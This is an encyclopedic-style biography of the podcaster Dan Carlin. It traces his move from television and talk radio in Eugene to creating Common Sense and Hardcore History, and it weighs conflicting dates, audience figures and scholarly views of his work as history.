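# Dan Carlin: career from radio journalism to Hardcore History and The End Is Always Near

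## How did a history graduate become a talk-radio host, and why did he leave radio?

Dan Carlin (born 1965) is an American broadcaster who hosts *Hardcore History*, a history podcast whose episodes can run for hours. It is one of the most popular American podcasts, and listeners download each episode millions of times, according to *What's more hardcore than history?*, a 2025 profile from his old university, CU Boulder. Before starting it, he worked in commercial television and talk radio, then at an internet company that failed, and then hosted a podcast on politics, *Common Sense*.

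Carlin earned a bachelor's degree in history at the University of Colorado Boulder, though he does not think it makes him a historian. CU Boulder's *Dan Carlin* lists him in the class of 1989. He had been interested in history since childhood, when he received R.J. Unstead's *Looking at History* during a stay in England and learned from its British point of view that there is more than one way to see the past. He also studied political science at Boulder, where Robert Pois influenced him deeply. CU Boulder's *Podcaster of the Past*, a 2019 magazine article, describes Pois as a specialist in modern German history with a captivating classroom style. In a 2010 interview, replayed in Metacast's *197. Dan Carlin (replay)* (2021), Carlin recalled a professor, whom he did not name, bringing in medical photographs of men with First World War wounds, including one who was walking around in the 1920s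 with a hole right through his head. Carlin said an early *Hardcore History* episode grew out of that class.

Carlin saw news reporting as a way to use his history education. He told Eugene Weekly in 2014 that the reporters he liked while learning the trade were all history majors (*Living History*). He started in television news in Los Angeles. Biographical summaries say he covered the riots there in the spring of 1992, but they cite his own Talks at Google appearance, *The New Golden Age of Oral Historical Storytelling* (2017), so the detail comes from Carlin's recollection, not newsroom records.

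Accounts differ on why Carlin moved to Eugene, Oregon. He told Eugene Weekly that he came for "a job as a television reporter way back in 1992", and the paper identified him as a former reporter for KVAL, a local television station. According to the CU Boulder magazine article, he moved there to work in radio. The television account is better supported, because Carlin gave it himself, with a year, and the newspaper named a station. The magazine's version is a one-line summary of his career, and it probably combines his move to Eugene with a later start in radio, since the usual date for his first radio programme is 1994. If he did cover the riots from a Los Angeles newsroom, he must have moved after early May 1992.

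Carlin has said he was a decent reporter but bad at television. In Last Podcast on the Left's *Hardcore Historians, an Interview with Dan Carlin* (2023), he described filming a station promo in which he only had to turn to the camera and smile. Colleagues needed about five takes, but he was near his forty-ninth when the cameraman, a friend, suggested it wasn't going to work. He also disliked that promotion meant moving to a bigger city every couple of years. Audio suited him better because, as he told CU Boulder, "all that mattered was what you said, and how you said it."

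### Talk radio in Eugene

A talk-radio host gives opinions and takes listeners' calls in a fixed slot each day. A station can produce a show itself or buy a syndicated one, which a company makes once and sells to many stations. A syndicated show gives a local station a famous host, but a host in another state will not spend the afternoon on local issues in Eugene. Each station where Carlin worked could reach only listeners within range of its signal.

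A radio host's time slot matters as much as the host, because listeners stay on from the previous show. In the 1990s Carlin's show ran between those of two right-wing hosts, and he inherited their audience. He called himself "the Martian in the day part" (a day part is a block of the radio schedule). He told Last Podcast on the Left that he and these listeners did not like each other much, and he used to yell at them on air. Radio listeners also tune in and out all the time, so it is easier to start a quarrel in a minute than to build an argument over an hour.

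The best-documented part of Carlin's radio career is a dispute over *The Savage Nation*, the conservative host Michael Savage's syndicated programme, which had been airing on KUGN, an AM station in Eugene. KUGN replaced it with "CrossTalk", a local programme that Carlin presented from 4 to 6 p.m. Reinhard (2003), the news editor of the University of Oregon's student newspaper, reported the change in a front-page article on 6 January 2003, *KUGN's un-Savage broadcasting*. The article gave the new show's start as "Wednesday", which readers would have taken to mean New Year's Day. The next day the paper printed a correction saying that Carlin had been on the air since 18 December 2002.

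The quarrel was over KUGN calling itself the "voice of the Ducks", after the university's teams. The station paid the university more than $1 million a year for the right to use that name and broadcast the university's sports. For months, student and community groups had objected that this tied the university to what they considered racist remarks by Savage. They had not asked KUGN to drop him, according to Lacy Ogan, spokeswoman for the student government. They wanted the station to separate its talk shows from its sports broadcasts, or the university to separate itself from the station.

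KUGN's management described the switch as a business decision. G. Michael Donovan, who managed the six Eugene-area stations of KUGN's owner, Cumulus Broadcasting, told Reinhard that the station had wanted a show on local issues long before the protests. But he also credited the protests with drawing attention to alternatives "we didn't know were available". He had reasons to discount student opinion, because KUGN reached 53,000 different people in a typical week and most students, as he and Carlin both pointed out, listened to music. The Oregon Daily Emerald (2003) reported that Savage's fans had complained in hundreds of angry emails and calls.

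Conservatives called the removal censorship. Jarrett White, chairman of the College Republicans, suspected that university groups had played a part in it and worried that it would become a trend. Conservatives were not the only ones with suspicions. *One less Savage shouldn’t end campus debate about UO name* (2003), an Oregon Daily Emerald editorial, raised the possibility that the university's communications office had pressured the station, but acknowledged that this was speculation. The censorship charge depends largely on whether it did, because a private company that drops a syndicated show is making a programming choice, whereas pressure from a public university would be more serious. Nobody produced evidence of such pressure, though the station did have a motive to keep the university happy because its broadcast contract for 2003–2004 was not yet final.

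Although Carlin had gained from Savage's removal, he sided with broadcasters against the protesters. He saw no need for disclaimers on controversial programmes, since "all talk is understood to be opinion". Savage "wasn't my kind of guy, either", he told the Oregon Daily Emerald, "but if students think they should have control over content, where does that end?" This did not quite answer the students, who said they were asking for control over the university's name. Carlin expected trouble from both camps and doubted that the student groups would like him much better than Savage.

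### The "amateur content" company

Reinhard introduced the new host as a "former radio personality and entrepreneur". Carlin's business began after he shouted at his radio audience about what they were willing to do to create positive change. A listener left a message at the station saying that if Carlin wanted to know, they should have dinner. Carlin went, with some misgivings, and met a programmer his own age who looked like the cartoon engineer Dilbert with hair down to his waist. The man had written software for the Newton, Apple's early handheld computer. He proposed to invent a way to put Carlin's show on the internet, which Carlin would then show people how to use.

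This account of what followed comes mostly from Carlin's interview with Morgan DeLisle in *Dan Carlin’s A Brief History of Podcasting*. The listener hired him away from radio to develop "amateur content" (audio and video by people outside the professional media). Carlin then started a company with some friends, and they pitched the idea to venture capitalists for eight years.

The investors' one objection was that anybody good enough to attract an audience was already being paid for it. Carlin answered that "quantity has a quality of its own". If people made millions of pieces and only one per cent were excellent, there would still be tens of thousands of excellent ones. The arithmetic is right, but the argument doesn't explain how an audience would find those pieces or who would pay for them. Carlin's later success doesn't refute the investors, because he had already been a paid professional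 in television and radio. It is better evidence that broadcasting in one city was a poor test of how many people might want to hear him.

The listener's idea was early, but it had a precedent. XRAY.fm's *‘Geek of the Week’ and the Beginning of Internet Radio* recounts that Carl Malamud started *Geek of the Week*, an internet talk show that people could also download, in 1993. The public lacked a practical way to receive such shows until three developments provided one, which DeLisle describes in order.

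The MP3 format shrank audio files to about a tenth of their original size, but a portable player in 1998 had 32 megabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 minutes of good sound. A two-hour talk show would have needed nearly four times that much memory and taken hours to download over a telephone line. Broadband, which spread from about 2001, removed much of the delay.

The next development was the feed, a list published in a format called RSS. A listener's software checks the list for new episodes and downloads them automatically. The software developer Dave Winer adapted RSS to carry audio, and in 2003 he shared the work with Christopher Lydon, who was posting recorded interviews on a blog. In 2004 Adam Curry, a former MTV presenter, offered readers a script that moved the files into iTunes, Apple's music program.

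Apple then added a podcast directory to iTunes 4.9 in 2005. Listeners could find and subscribe to shows in one place, where programmes made in a spare room were listed alongside those from national networks. This partly addressed the weakness in Carlin's argument about the one per cent. *Common Sense* appeared the same month.

### Dates that do not agree

Carlin has told the dinner story many times, and the year moves. Set beside the radio dates, the record looks like this:

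| Date | Radio | Internet venture |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Usual starting date for Carlin's programmes | Dinner with the listener, as told to Last Podcast on the Left |
| 1995 | | Start of the "dream" of internet radio, as told to Merion West, an online magazine |
| About 1996 | | Dinner with the listener, in DeLisle |
| About 1997 to 2005 | | Eight years of pitches, counting back from the first podcast |
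| 18 December 2002 | "CrossTalk" begins on KUGN | |
| January 2003 | Reinhard calls Carlin a "former radio personality and entrepreneur" | |
| 2004 | Usual end date for his programmes | |
| 2005 | | First episodes of *Common Sense* |

The dates given for the dinner differ by two years, which is ordinary fading of memory. The other discrepancies are harder to explain. Summaries of Carlin's career say his radio programmes ran from 1994 to 2004, but a local reporter called him a *former* radio personality in January 2003, so he must have spent some time off the air before "CrossTalk". His account on Last Podcast on the Left allows for this gap. In that version, the listener's scheme came too early, Carlin went back to commercial radio, and he helped to found a technology company only later, "down the line". DeLisle gives a single stretch of eight years, which is possible only if Carlin was pitching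 investors while presenting two hours of radio in the afternoon, or if the eight years cover two separate ventures. Neither account names the company, and its opening and closing dates are unknown.

### Why he left

Carlin's fullest explanation for leaving radio concerns station ownership. He told Merion West that when he started, companies could own only a few stations, and the managers were usually in the building, where a host could talk to them. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 then lifted the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own. A few corporations bought hundreds each, and hosts began taking orders from programme directors several states away. In the 2010 Metacast interview, much closer to the events, he had already complained that corporate radio stifled him and said he had thought about giving up radio altogether.

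The KUGN episode partly supports this explanation, since Cumulus, one of the two chains Carlin names, owned the station and five others in the area. But the dates make it less convincing as a full explanation. If he began in 1994, he had about two years in the kind of radio he remembers fondly before the law changed, and in 2002 he went to work for one of the chains he blames. A Cumulus manager in Eugene also dropped a national show to make room for a local one.

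Carlin also likes to say that after podcasting, even a radio job in New York would feel like a demotion, because it would reach only one city while a podcast can be heard anywhere. This explains why he stayed out of radio better than it explains why he left.

His disputes with managers fit the dates more closely. The Los Angeles Times' *Political podcaster Dan Carlin has an unusual spin on rage* (2016) reports that he clashed regularly with his bosses at a Eugene station in the early 2000s over how far to play up conflict. The article does not name the station, though the period matches his time at KUGN, and it does not include the managers' side. Carlin thought there was a way to discuss the country's divisions without adding to the noise. He had done plenty of shouting on air himself and did not object to anger as such, but he told the paper it was good only when it had a goal. He disliked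 manufactured anger and gave up a steady salary to get away from it. With podcasts, he said, "you don't have people artificially yelling at you."

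## How did Common Sense and Hardcore History begin and find an audience?

Carlin had just left radio when he started his first podcast, *Common Sense*. He told DeLisle that it was "an extension of the radio show", with more freedom, but still something he had created while working within a station's limits. His internet company had been making programmes without releasing them. Shortly before Apple added podcasts to iTunes, the team got a tip that Apple had something big coming and put out the first episodes that month. In *Podcasting Luminaries*, an interview for Libsyn, which hosts his audio files, Carlin gave the date as June 2005.

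Those first shows are hard to find now. In *Ra-Tan Lines*, a 2020 review for a student newspaper at the University of Waterloo in Canada, Varghese found nothing on sale older than episode 50, from 2006. Varghese thought Carlin sounded more bombastic then but already held many of his later positions. In July 2006, Carlin wrote a mock health warning for the show that described "partisanism" as a disease affecting 60 per cent of Americans and recommended an injection of common sense.

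### The Martian's politics

Carlin calls himself a political "Martian", meaning that he looks at American politics like a visitor with no stake in either party. Apple's description of *Common Sense with Dan Carlin* also includes a warning about his "penchant for making everyone in the audience mad at him eventually". He says he wants an America that matches its "marketing material". According to Varghese, this means a smaller federal government, more personal privacy, less corruption and an end to the Democrats' and Republicans' shared hold on power. He also wants fewer foreign wars, and presidents who defer to Congress.

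These views don't match either party's platform, and some have changed. Carlin describes himself as a fiscal conservative, but in March 2017 he argued for universal health care on fiscal grounds, because Americans spend so much on medicine for what they get. He had opposed it in 2006. Varghese pointed out that if the United States intervened less abroad, as Carlin wants, its allies might have to spend far more on their own defence.

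Carlin's view of torture shows how he reasons. He told Eugene Weekly in December 2014 that after the September 11 attacks the country was going to "do un-American things" whoever was president, but he was angry that it had not recovered since. He argued that Americans' flattering myths about themselves are useful, though partly false, because people who believe them feel bad when they fall short, as they did after locking up Japanese Americans in the Second World War. He didn't think the government felt bad about torture. This is a forgiving view of the original decision for someone who calls himself a civil libertarian, and shame years later does little to help the prisoners.

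Carlin is also more interested in why voters are angry than in whether they are right. He warned leaders that voters whose needs go unmet for too long "will kill you" in "Revenge of the Gangrenous Finger", an episode released on 27 June 2016, four days after Britain voted to leave the European Union. Every system has losers, and he asked how many a society could have before they made everyone else feel their pain.

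This is an argument about prudence. A politician could accept it and still think leaving the EU was a terrible idea, and Carlin didn't say whether it was. But people can blame almost any upset at the polls on neglected needs, so a government can't learn from the argument which needs to meet or whether leaving the EU would meet them. The Los Angeles Times, which admired his Brexit commentary, similarly complained that his reluctance to take definite positions can lead the show into generalities.

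Carlin was less reticent about Donald Trump. In his notes for an April 2016 episode, he wrote that Trump had got under his skin by being willing to cross "traditional American moral fault lines". A month later he called a Trump presidency inconceivable, but still discussed whether one might change American foreign policy.

In *A Recipe for Caesar*, a later episode of the show, Carlin (2020) traced his sympathy for angry voters to talk radio. He had grown up in a film family in Los Angeles and studied in Boulder, both liberal places. Then he spent 12 years, "on and off", talking to conservative callers, many from the ranching and farming country east of Oregon's mountains. They sometimes convinced him they were right. More often he learned how much an issue mattered to them, and he decided that if a large group of people cares that much about something, everyone else had better care about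 it too. He described his callers more warmly here than on Last Podcast on the Left, where he said he and his radio audience mostly disliked each other. He may have come to appreciate them more after he stopped taking their calls.

### His mother-in-law's question

Carlin used to tell his family horrifying stories from history. His mother-in-law asked why he didn't do a podcast about them, since he already had one on current events. He said he couldn't because you had to be a historian. As he told Eugene Weekly, she replied, "I didn't realize you had to be a historian to tell stories."

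In the version he told DeLisle, he lacked a doctorate, but the conversation was otherwise the same. He decided he could do the show if he organised it around storytelling. It was the first podcast he had made from scratch, and he called it *Hardcore History* because he planned to cover the "twisty, twilight-zone type stuff". He aimed it at people who already knew the history so that he wouldn't have to teach it. Listeners liked the early episodes but asked for more context, and the show got longer as he added it.

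Carlin released the first episode of *Hardcore History*, "Alexander Versus Hitler", on 26 July 2006. It lasted 16 minutes. Some accounts mistakenly date the show to 2005, probably because Carlin started podcasting that year and the front page of his website, *Thinking Outside Pandora's Box*, uses 2005 for his work as a whole while mostly describing the history show. The mother-in-law story also makes sense only if *Common Sense* came first.

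### Getting in early

For the first year, Carlin had no clear idea how many people were listening. He got usable figures only after moving to Libsyn in the summer of 2006. The audience was small enough that he ran his own message boards and was on first-name terms with many of their users.

Carlin and his broadcast partner planned to establish themselves in podcasting early and defend their position as others arrived. He compared this to the Oklahoma land rush, when settlers raced to claim plots. They expected the big media companies to come eventually, and Carlin thought this would help. The sports network ESPN saw podcasts as another way to distribute its existing shows, but when it told viewers they could catch a missed programme as a podcast, it had to persuade them to learn a new and slightly awkward technology. Once they had learned how to get one podcast, they could get any other,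 including Carlin's.

Apple's directory also helped by listing amateur podcasts alongside ESPN's programmes. Carlin told Eugene Weekly that a more conventional company would have kept ESPN apart from "all these guys doing the show out of the garage". Early podcasters also promoted and interviewed each other. Radio programmes that air at the same time compete for listeners, but people can hear one podcast today and another tomorrow, so podcasters lost very little by recommending a rival.

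These are Carlin's own explanations, and they apply just as well to other people who started podcasts in 2005 and never found many listeners. They explain how an independent show could become popular better than why his did. Carlin told Eugene Weekly that he didn't know why. His best guess was that a small share of any audience, say half of one per cent, really likes his work. "In Eugene, that's like five people," he said, but the same share of all podcast listeners is a lot of people.

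Keeping old episodes available also helped the shows find an audience. A good radio show was gone as soon as it ended, but Carlin thought of podcasts as more like record albums and cared about how many people would ever hear an episode. A listener who discovered *Hardcore History* in 2014 could go back and get years of earlier shows.

### What the download figures count

Download figures count requests for a file, so they can overstate the audience, because podcast apps may automatically download episodes that nobody plays. They can also miss listeners. The Los Angeles Times noted that people who streamed *Common Sense* from Carlin's website were harder to count.

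The best-documented audience figure is for the last part of "Blueprint for Armageddon", Carlin's series on the First World War, which he released on 6 May 2015. It had about 350,000 downloads in its first 24 hours, according to The A.V. Club's *Almost a million people have downloaded President Obama's WTF interview*. This was the record among shows hosted by Libsyn until June, when the comedian Marc Maron's interview with Barack Obama got 735,063. Libsyn called its figures "download requests" in a press release reprinted in *Maron and Obama Break Single Day Record For Most Downloads* (2015).

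The totals are much vaguer, and several come from organisations with a reason to promote Carlin, such as United Talent, the agency that offers him as a speaker.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Almost 3 million | All *Hardcore History* downloads | Eugene Weekly, print |
| December 2014 | Almost 70 million | All *Hardcore History* downloads | Eugene Weekly, web |
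| May 2015 | About 350,000 | One *Hardcore History* episode in 24 hours | The A.V. Club |
| July 2016 | About 700,000 | Each *Common Sense* episode | Los Angeles Times |
| 2025 | More than 100 million | All *Hardcore History* downloads | United Talent |
| Undated | Hundreds of millions | Both podcasts together | CU Boulder |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions | Carlin's shows | Carlin's website |

The two Eugene Weekly figures come from the print and web versions of the same article, and the web version's 70 million downloads is probably correct. Carlin had released 53 numbered episodes by then. The print version's 3 million would be about 57,000 downloads per episode, which is hard to believe of a show that got six times as many in one day the following May. Seventy million would be about 1.3 million per episode, which fits the later figures much better. If the web version is correct, United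 Talent's 100 million is likely an old number that the agency never updated.

*Hardcore History* won Best Classic Podcast in iTunes' Best of 2014, Best Educational Podcast at the 2015 Podcast Awards, and the first iHeartRadio award for Best History Podcast, in 2019. Slate ranked the show's "Ghosts of the Ostfront", about the Eastern Front of the Second World War, fifth among the best podcast episodes ever.

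### How the shows pay

Carlin gives new episodes away and sells most of the old ones. In 2026 the free *Hardcore History* feed held 13 of the show's 74 numbered episodes. His website sells earlier ones singly or in compilations, along with old episodes of *Common Sense*, shirts, hats and art. So a new listener can try several long shows before paying anything. This approach probably suits the history podcast better than the political one, because a series on the Mongols goes out of date more slowly than a discussion of the 2006 Congress.

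The site also asks for donations, and Carlin told DeLisle that the shows were still "listener supported". He also earns money from advertising, and could show advertisers Libsyn's audience figures. By 2016 he could support himself and his family from podcasting, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Why Common Sense went quiet

Carlin released more than a dozen episodes of *Common Sense* in 2016, four or five in 2017 and one in 2018, then nothing for 22 months. His notes for an October 2017 episode already described how hard it was to work in a culture where "everyone is outraged all the time about everything".

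When Carlin came back on 1 April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, he said he had recorded shows during the gap and thrown them all away, using up time he could have spent on *Hardcore History*. None had met his standard of doing no harm. He worried about contributing to what he called a "tit-for-tat retribution cycle", in which each side answers the other's last offence and the conflict gets worse over generations.

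His model was the late Roman Republic, where political violence grew from the time of the Gracchi brothers, two reforming politicians, to the civil wars of the generals Marius and Sulla, and Julius Caesar eventually took power. Carlin argued that someone like Caesar, who ends the fighting by ending the republic, can look like a peacemaker to people who have lived with enough killing. He conceded that Rome and the United States are different in millions of ways and that he couldn't say how far along the cycle Americans were, so the comparison is useful as a warning but not as a forecast.

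He wanted to break the cycle because he thought it made persuasion impossible. You can try to change someone's ideas, but if you decide that the people themselves are the problem, he said, "the best you're going to hope for is some long-term re-education camps". He also thought that treating every Trump voter as a Nazi, or every Bernie Sanders supporter as a Maoist, helped the few real extremists hide among the rest. He believed that most Americans weren't very angry with each other, but admitted that this was a gut feeling.

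Carlin blamed much of the anger on people who made money from it. The last time he almost got into a physical fight as an adult was with a radio programme director over "artificial heat". If the phones weren't ringing, a host could bring up a politician's plan for gun control to get people to call, even though the station didn't care about the Second Amendment either way. The format encouraged this because a host had at most eight minutes before the first break. Carlin knew hosts who would have switched from conservative to liberal if a consultant had said liberals were getting the ratings.

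This is first-hand evidence about AM radio, but weaker evidence about cable television and social media, to which he extended the argument. He acknowledged that a former talk-show host might see media behind everything, as a surgeon tends to recommend surgery. He also had no way to remove the profit motive. He was more hopeful about the pandemic, which he thought might remind people that they needed their neighbours and lead governments to treat spare hospital beds as insurance instead of waste.

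Carlin was even-handed towards voters but critical of Trump. He found Trump's attitude to the office "repellent" and said he would have supported impeachment, though he would have impeached many earlier presidents too. He thought Trump was a symptom of an underlying conflict and had made it worse, so he didn't expect it to end when Trump left. That September he said he would vote for Joe Biden, after voting for neither major party since 1992.

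This wasn't enough for some listeners. One reviewer on the show's Apple page wrote that Carlin "lost his spine during the trump era". Varghese was more sympathetic, but thought Carlin had decided that polarisation was the country's greatest problem without proposing a solution. Varghese also noticed that Carlin made no episode about the killing of George Floyd but tweeted about it often. The tweets seemed inconsistent with his worry about adding to the noise.

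### Other projects and recent work

The podcaster Joe Rogan once advised Carlin never to give up the podcast, because it "makes everything else possible". Most of Carlin's other projects have grown out of *Hardcore History*. He runs a second feed, *Dan Carlin's Hardcore History: Addendum*, for interviews and pieces that don't fit the main show. His guests have included many historians, the actor Tom Hanks, and Elon Musk, who discussed engineering in war. The episodes are usually shorter than the main show's, but a February 2024 episode on the Holocaust with the historian Dan Stone lasts more than three hours.

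In 2019 Carlin co-created *War Remains*, a virtual-reality work about the Western Front in the First World War. Visitors wear a wireless headset that places them in the trenches while he narrates. It opened at the Tribeca Film Festival in New York and later went on display at the National World War I Museum in Kansas City. He also spoke at Stanford in October 2017 and at a Harvard audio conference in November 2018. The Boston broadcaster WGBH streamed the Harvard talk as *A Hardcore Conversation with Dan Carlin* (2018).

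Carlin released eight episodes across his three feeds in 2025. Two were of *Common Sense*, his first since a short March 2022 show on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the first, in March 2025, he warned about the growing power of the presidency, an old theme of his. In the second, in November, he defended Democratic lawmakers who had reminded soldiers of their constitutional oaths, arguing that soldiers' individual judgement protects everyone. Apple's listing for *Common Sense* has since grown by one episode and shows activity in 2026, so he has apparently made at least one more.

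In the four *Addendum* episodes of 2025, Carlin talked with the journalist Zeinab Badawi about the African kingdom of Kush, the television host Mike Rowe about jobs and politics, Henry Sledge about his father's war memoir, and the historian Alex Wellerstein about Truman and the atomic bomb. On the main feed, *Dan Carlin's Hardcore History*, he has been releasing a series on Alexander the Great called "Mania for Subjugation". The second part came out in January 2025 and the third that December. The fourth came out on 31 July 2026 and takes about four hours to cover the lead-up to the Battle of Issus, where Alexander fought the Persian king, and the battle itself.

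## How does Carlin make an episode, and is the result history?

In the first *Hardcore History* episode, the 16-minute "Alexander Versus Hitler", Carlin asked which of the two men was worse. According to *Democratizing History* (Garwood-Bish, 2022), a master's thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, he said that people in expanding empires had admired Alexander the Great, while people in times of growing civil liberties had despised him. He asked whether people 2,500 years from now would look at Hitler as calmly as people now look at Alexander. The episode sounds like an argument between students, as Carlin intended. He told Last Podcast on the Left that he didn't "really give you any history" in the early shows.

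When listeners asked for more background, Carlin doubted that anyone would sit through 60 minutes of it. They told him, "we have pause buttons." Episodes grew to roughly an hour between 2006 and 2008. In July 2008 he began "Punic Nightmares", a three-part series on the wars between Rome and Carthage that lasts more than three and a half hours. By August 2014 a single episode, the fourth part of his First World War series, lasted 3 hours and 56 minutes. "Supernova in the East", on Japan and the Second World War, came out in six parts between 2018 and 2021 and lasts more than 26 hours. The latest part of his Alexander series, from July 2026, lasts about four hours, so his episodes are about as long now as in 2014.

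Requests for context explain the growth of episodes from 16 minutes to an hour better than their later growth to four hours. When the Last Podcast hosts asked Carlin how far back to go, he admitted that context has no natural stopping point. He had just been reading a medieval chronicle that began with Noah's flood. He also compared podcasting to a "giant whiteboard", with none of radio's time limits or compulsory breaks. As the show became more popular, according to Garwood-Bish, he no longer had to release an episode every month and could spend longer on each one.

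### Months of reading and no script

Carlin picks subjects that obsessed him at some point, so he has something to build on. He says he won't do a show on 17th-century India because he doesn't know anything about it. He then reads for months. He compares the end of the process to finals week at college, with plenty of caffeine and scattered pizza boxes, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2019).

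He also looks for what he and his colleagues call a "spine", a philosophical question that runs through the show. In "The Destroyer of Worlds", a six-hour episode on the early nuclear age, he asked whether people could learn to live with the power of the weapons they invent. He also considered people born after 1945, who have lived under the threat of nuclear weapons all their lives and may no longer notice it. Carlin thinks he has to add something like this, because otherwise listeners might as well read the books he used.

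Carlin records without a script. "I get up there and I just start talking," he told *Last Podcast on the Left*. He does edit the recordings, but he had to learn to do so. In one of the first episodes of *Common Sense*, he had to cough 15 minutes into a rant that was going well. He didn't have the button that radio hosts use to go off the air for a second, so he wanted to start again. His producer suggested that he pick up where he had left off. Carlin objected that this would ruin his skills for live radio, and the producer asked whether he was thinking of going back to it.

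Carlin improvises his wording more than his material, since he spends months reading the books beforehand and reads long passages from them aloud. But he also improvises the plan of a series. He told Eugene Weekly that the process is "jazz-like", though people imagine he works everything out meticulously in advance. He decides that a series on some war would be great and starts making it. The first show is usually not that difficult, and he finds out how hard the rest will be after he has already released it.

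### "Blueprint for Armageddon"

This happened with "Blueprint for Armageddon", his six-part series on the First World War. Three parts were out by late June 2014, and he released the sixth in May 2015. One of the Last Podcast hosts said the series runs for about 22 hours, and Carlin agreed that it was "something like that".

Hardcore History's *Blueprint for Armageddon IV* (2014) is about Verdun and the Somme, but Carlin starts with advertising and the problem of selling combat to the people who will have to do it. Before the war, British recruiters could offer regular pay, adventure and a handsome uniform. Once the fighting began, they also used shame. In August or early September 1914, an admiral organized patriotic young women to hand white feathers, a sign of cowardice, to men not in uniform.

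Carlin asks his listeners to imagine being 18 and having pretty women call them cowards on a hometown street, in front of people who know their families. He adds that their girlfriend will think it looks bad for her too. Then he tells them about a real boy, aged 16 and weighing less than 110 pounds, who was so ashamed that he went to enlist. The recruiter laughed at him, but he got in with a false age, height and weight. After imagining the embarrassment themselves, listeners can see why a child might go to the trenches to avoid more of it.

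He does much the same with the "pals" units, in which men from one street, pub or profession could serve together. He makes serving with friends sound like fun, and gives some of the units' cheerful names, such as the Grimsby Chums. "But then you get to watch your friends die," he says. One artillery barrage could kill or wound most of a unit, concentrating the grief in one town instead of spreading it across the country.

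Carlin often addresses his listeners directly. The Huffington Post's 2015 profile, *America's Best History Teacher Doesn't Work At A School*, opens with him discussing Genghis Khan. He asks listeners whether they would ever order the killing of an innocent woman, child or old person, and tells anyone who says no that they are "already off the potential 'great person' list". The question makes it harder to admire Genghis Khan from a distance.

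Carlin also uses quotations to support his decisions about how to tell the story. In the fourth part, he reads a long passage in which Winston Churchill objects to using the word "battles" for the drawn-out struggles in the middle of the war, as if they were larger versions of the decisive battles of the past. Carlin follows it with the historian Holger Herwig's description of wave after wave of attackers running into machine-gun fire. He then explains that he won't go through the battles one by one because he had tried different ways of telling them and found that they reached "a point of diminishing returns very quickly", as people became numb. Instead, he picked a few "signature battles" as settings for what individual soldiers went through.

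This is a sensible way to solve a storytelling problem, but a listener who hears about only a few representative battles may not learn how commanders varied their methods in 1915 and 1916. Carlin asks how slowly generals can be allowed to learn when soldiers are dying for their lessons, but he skips the Western Front battles of 1915, which would help to answer that question.

By December 2014, while recording the fifth part, Carlin was struggling. He told Eugene Weekly that the middle of the series was "quicksand-like" and that he didn't know how he would get out. A dozen or more countries had fought in the war, each with its own books and point of view, and publishers were bringing out more for the centenary. He had expected to drown in the reading at some point, but "it's another thing to experience the actual drowning". He had already released four parts, so he couldn't go back and revise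 them as he could have revised the early chapters of an unpublished book.

### "Copyright your faults"

In *Dan Carlin — Hardcore History, Building Podcasts, Creativity, and More*, Carlin told the podcaster Tim Ferriss (2014), "Just copyright your faults, man!", meaning that a broadcaster can turn a weakness of delivery into a trademark. Several listeners remembered the line. He follows this advice at the start of "Blueprint" IV, where he suggests that anyone who wants a cohesive story begin with part one, then adds that he probably couldn't deliver one anyway. This makes his digressions sound like part of the show. The advice is good for style, but joking about digressions doesn't correct a listener's mistaken idea about the Somme.

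### What scholars make of the show

Carlin calls himself "a fan of history, not a historian", and he repeats the point in his description of the show. He told Last Podcast on the Left that listeners can trust the historians on his reading lists "much, much better" than him. In a 2017 talk that Garwood-Bish quotes, he said the one thing a history major knows is "that you're not a historian".

The media scholar Andrew Salvati thinks Carlin's amateur approach has advantages. In *DIY Histories*, written while he was a doctoral candidate at Rutgers University, Salvati concedes that Carlin can be "rambling and melodramatic". But Carlin makes it clear when he is interpreting, and Salvati thinks this helps listeners see history as a conversation they can join. Salvati places the show in a tradition of oral storytelling that goes back to Herodotus, and he defends Carlin's habit of comparing the past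 with the present, which academic historians try to avoid. He relies on research by Roy Rosenzweig and David Thelen, who found that most Americans feel close to the past through their own lives and families, and that those interested in popular history dislike presentations that give them no credit for thinking critically.

In a 2015 journal article, Salvati called the show "fan (non)fiction", an amateur's intervention in a subject that scholars usually dominate. He explains why people enjoy the show more convincingly than what they learn from it. Rosenzweig and Thelen's findings suggest that Americans want to be trusted to judge history for themselves, but they don't show that Carlin's listeners do so. Listeners also can't interrupt a four-hour episode to ask Carlin where he read something.

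Garwood-Bish compared Carlin with Patrick Wyman, a podcaster who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the end of the western Roman Empire and turned it into a series, *The Fall of Rome*. They differ most clearly in how they treat other historians. Peter Heather, a specialist in the period, argues that the rise of the Huns set off the crises that brought down the western empire. Wyman tells his listeners, "I think he's wrong," arguing that the state was already crumbling and that the Huns didn't make the Romans mismanage the Goths or put incompetent emperors on the throne. Carlin more often reports experts' conflicting views. He told Last Podcast on the Left that his audience likes to hear historians disagree, and that he doesn't always pick a side.

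This is modest of him, but it leaves the hardest part to people who know less than he does. Garwood-Bish points out that two views can sound equally respectable on the show even when one has far better evidence. Carlin says that where perhaps 80 per cent of historians agree, he sometimes includes one of the other 20 per cent as an alternative. That works if he tells listeners the proportions. He leaves out people whose views are too far "off the map", and says he is sure he sometimes gets that judgement wrong.

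Garwood-Bish also found that Carlin depends heavily on other people's research. "Supernova in the East" draws on 86 texts, and Garwood-Bish counted only a handful by people who took part in the war. Some quotations are third-hand, such as Franklin Roosevelt's remark about General Douglas MacArthur's voice, which Carlin took from a book by the historian James Scott.

The reading for "Blueprint" looks better in this respect. Carlin lists 36 titles for the last part in *Dan's research and book list*, and at least nine are first-hand accounts, including a French corporal's notebooks, an Italian soldier's memoir and an Ottoman soldier's diary. The list also mixes academic studies with popular histories, and older standard works with *The Fall of the Ottomans*, which came out the same year as the episode. So it would be unfair to say that Carlin used only old or popular books. But the list doesn't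 connect any book to a specific claim, so a listener who doubts something in the episode may have to search all 36 titles to check it.

Relying on other people's research doesn't by itself make the show bad history. Amidon (2025) argues in *The History Teacher* that choosing and combining sources is a historian's skill, even if podcasters produce no new arguments. Her article, *History (Podcasts) for All*, covers three women's history podcasts, not Carlin's. She recommends such shows to teachers partly because they can change students' ideas of who counts as a historian. She also quotes Rachel O'Toole, a history professor at the University of California, Irvine, who says a successful history podcast must be immersive, make an argument from credible evidence, and have a clear beginning, middle and end. Carlin easily meets the first requirement, but he jokes about failing the last, and historians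 have questioned whether he makes enough of an argument.

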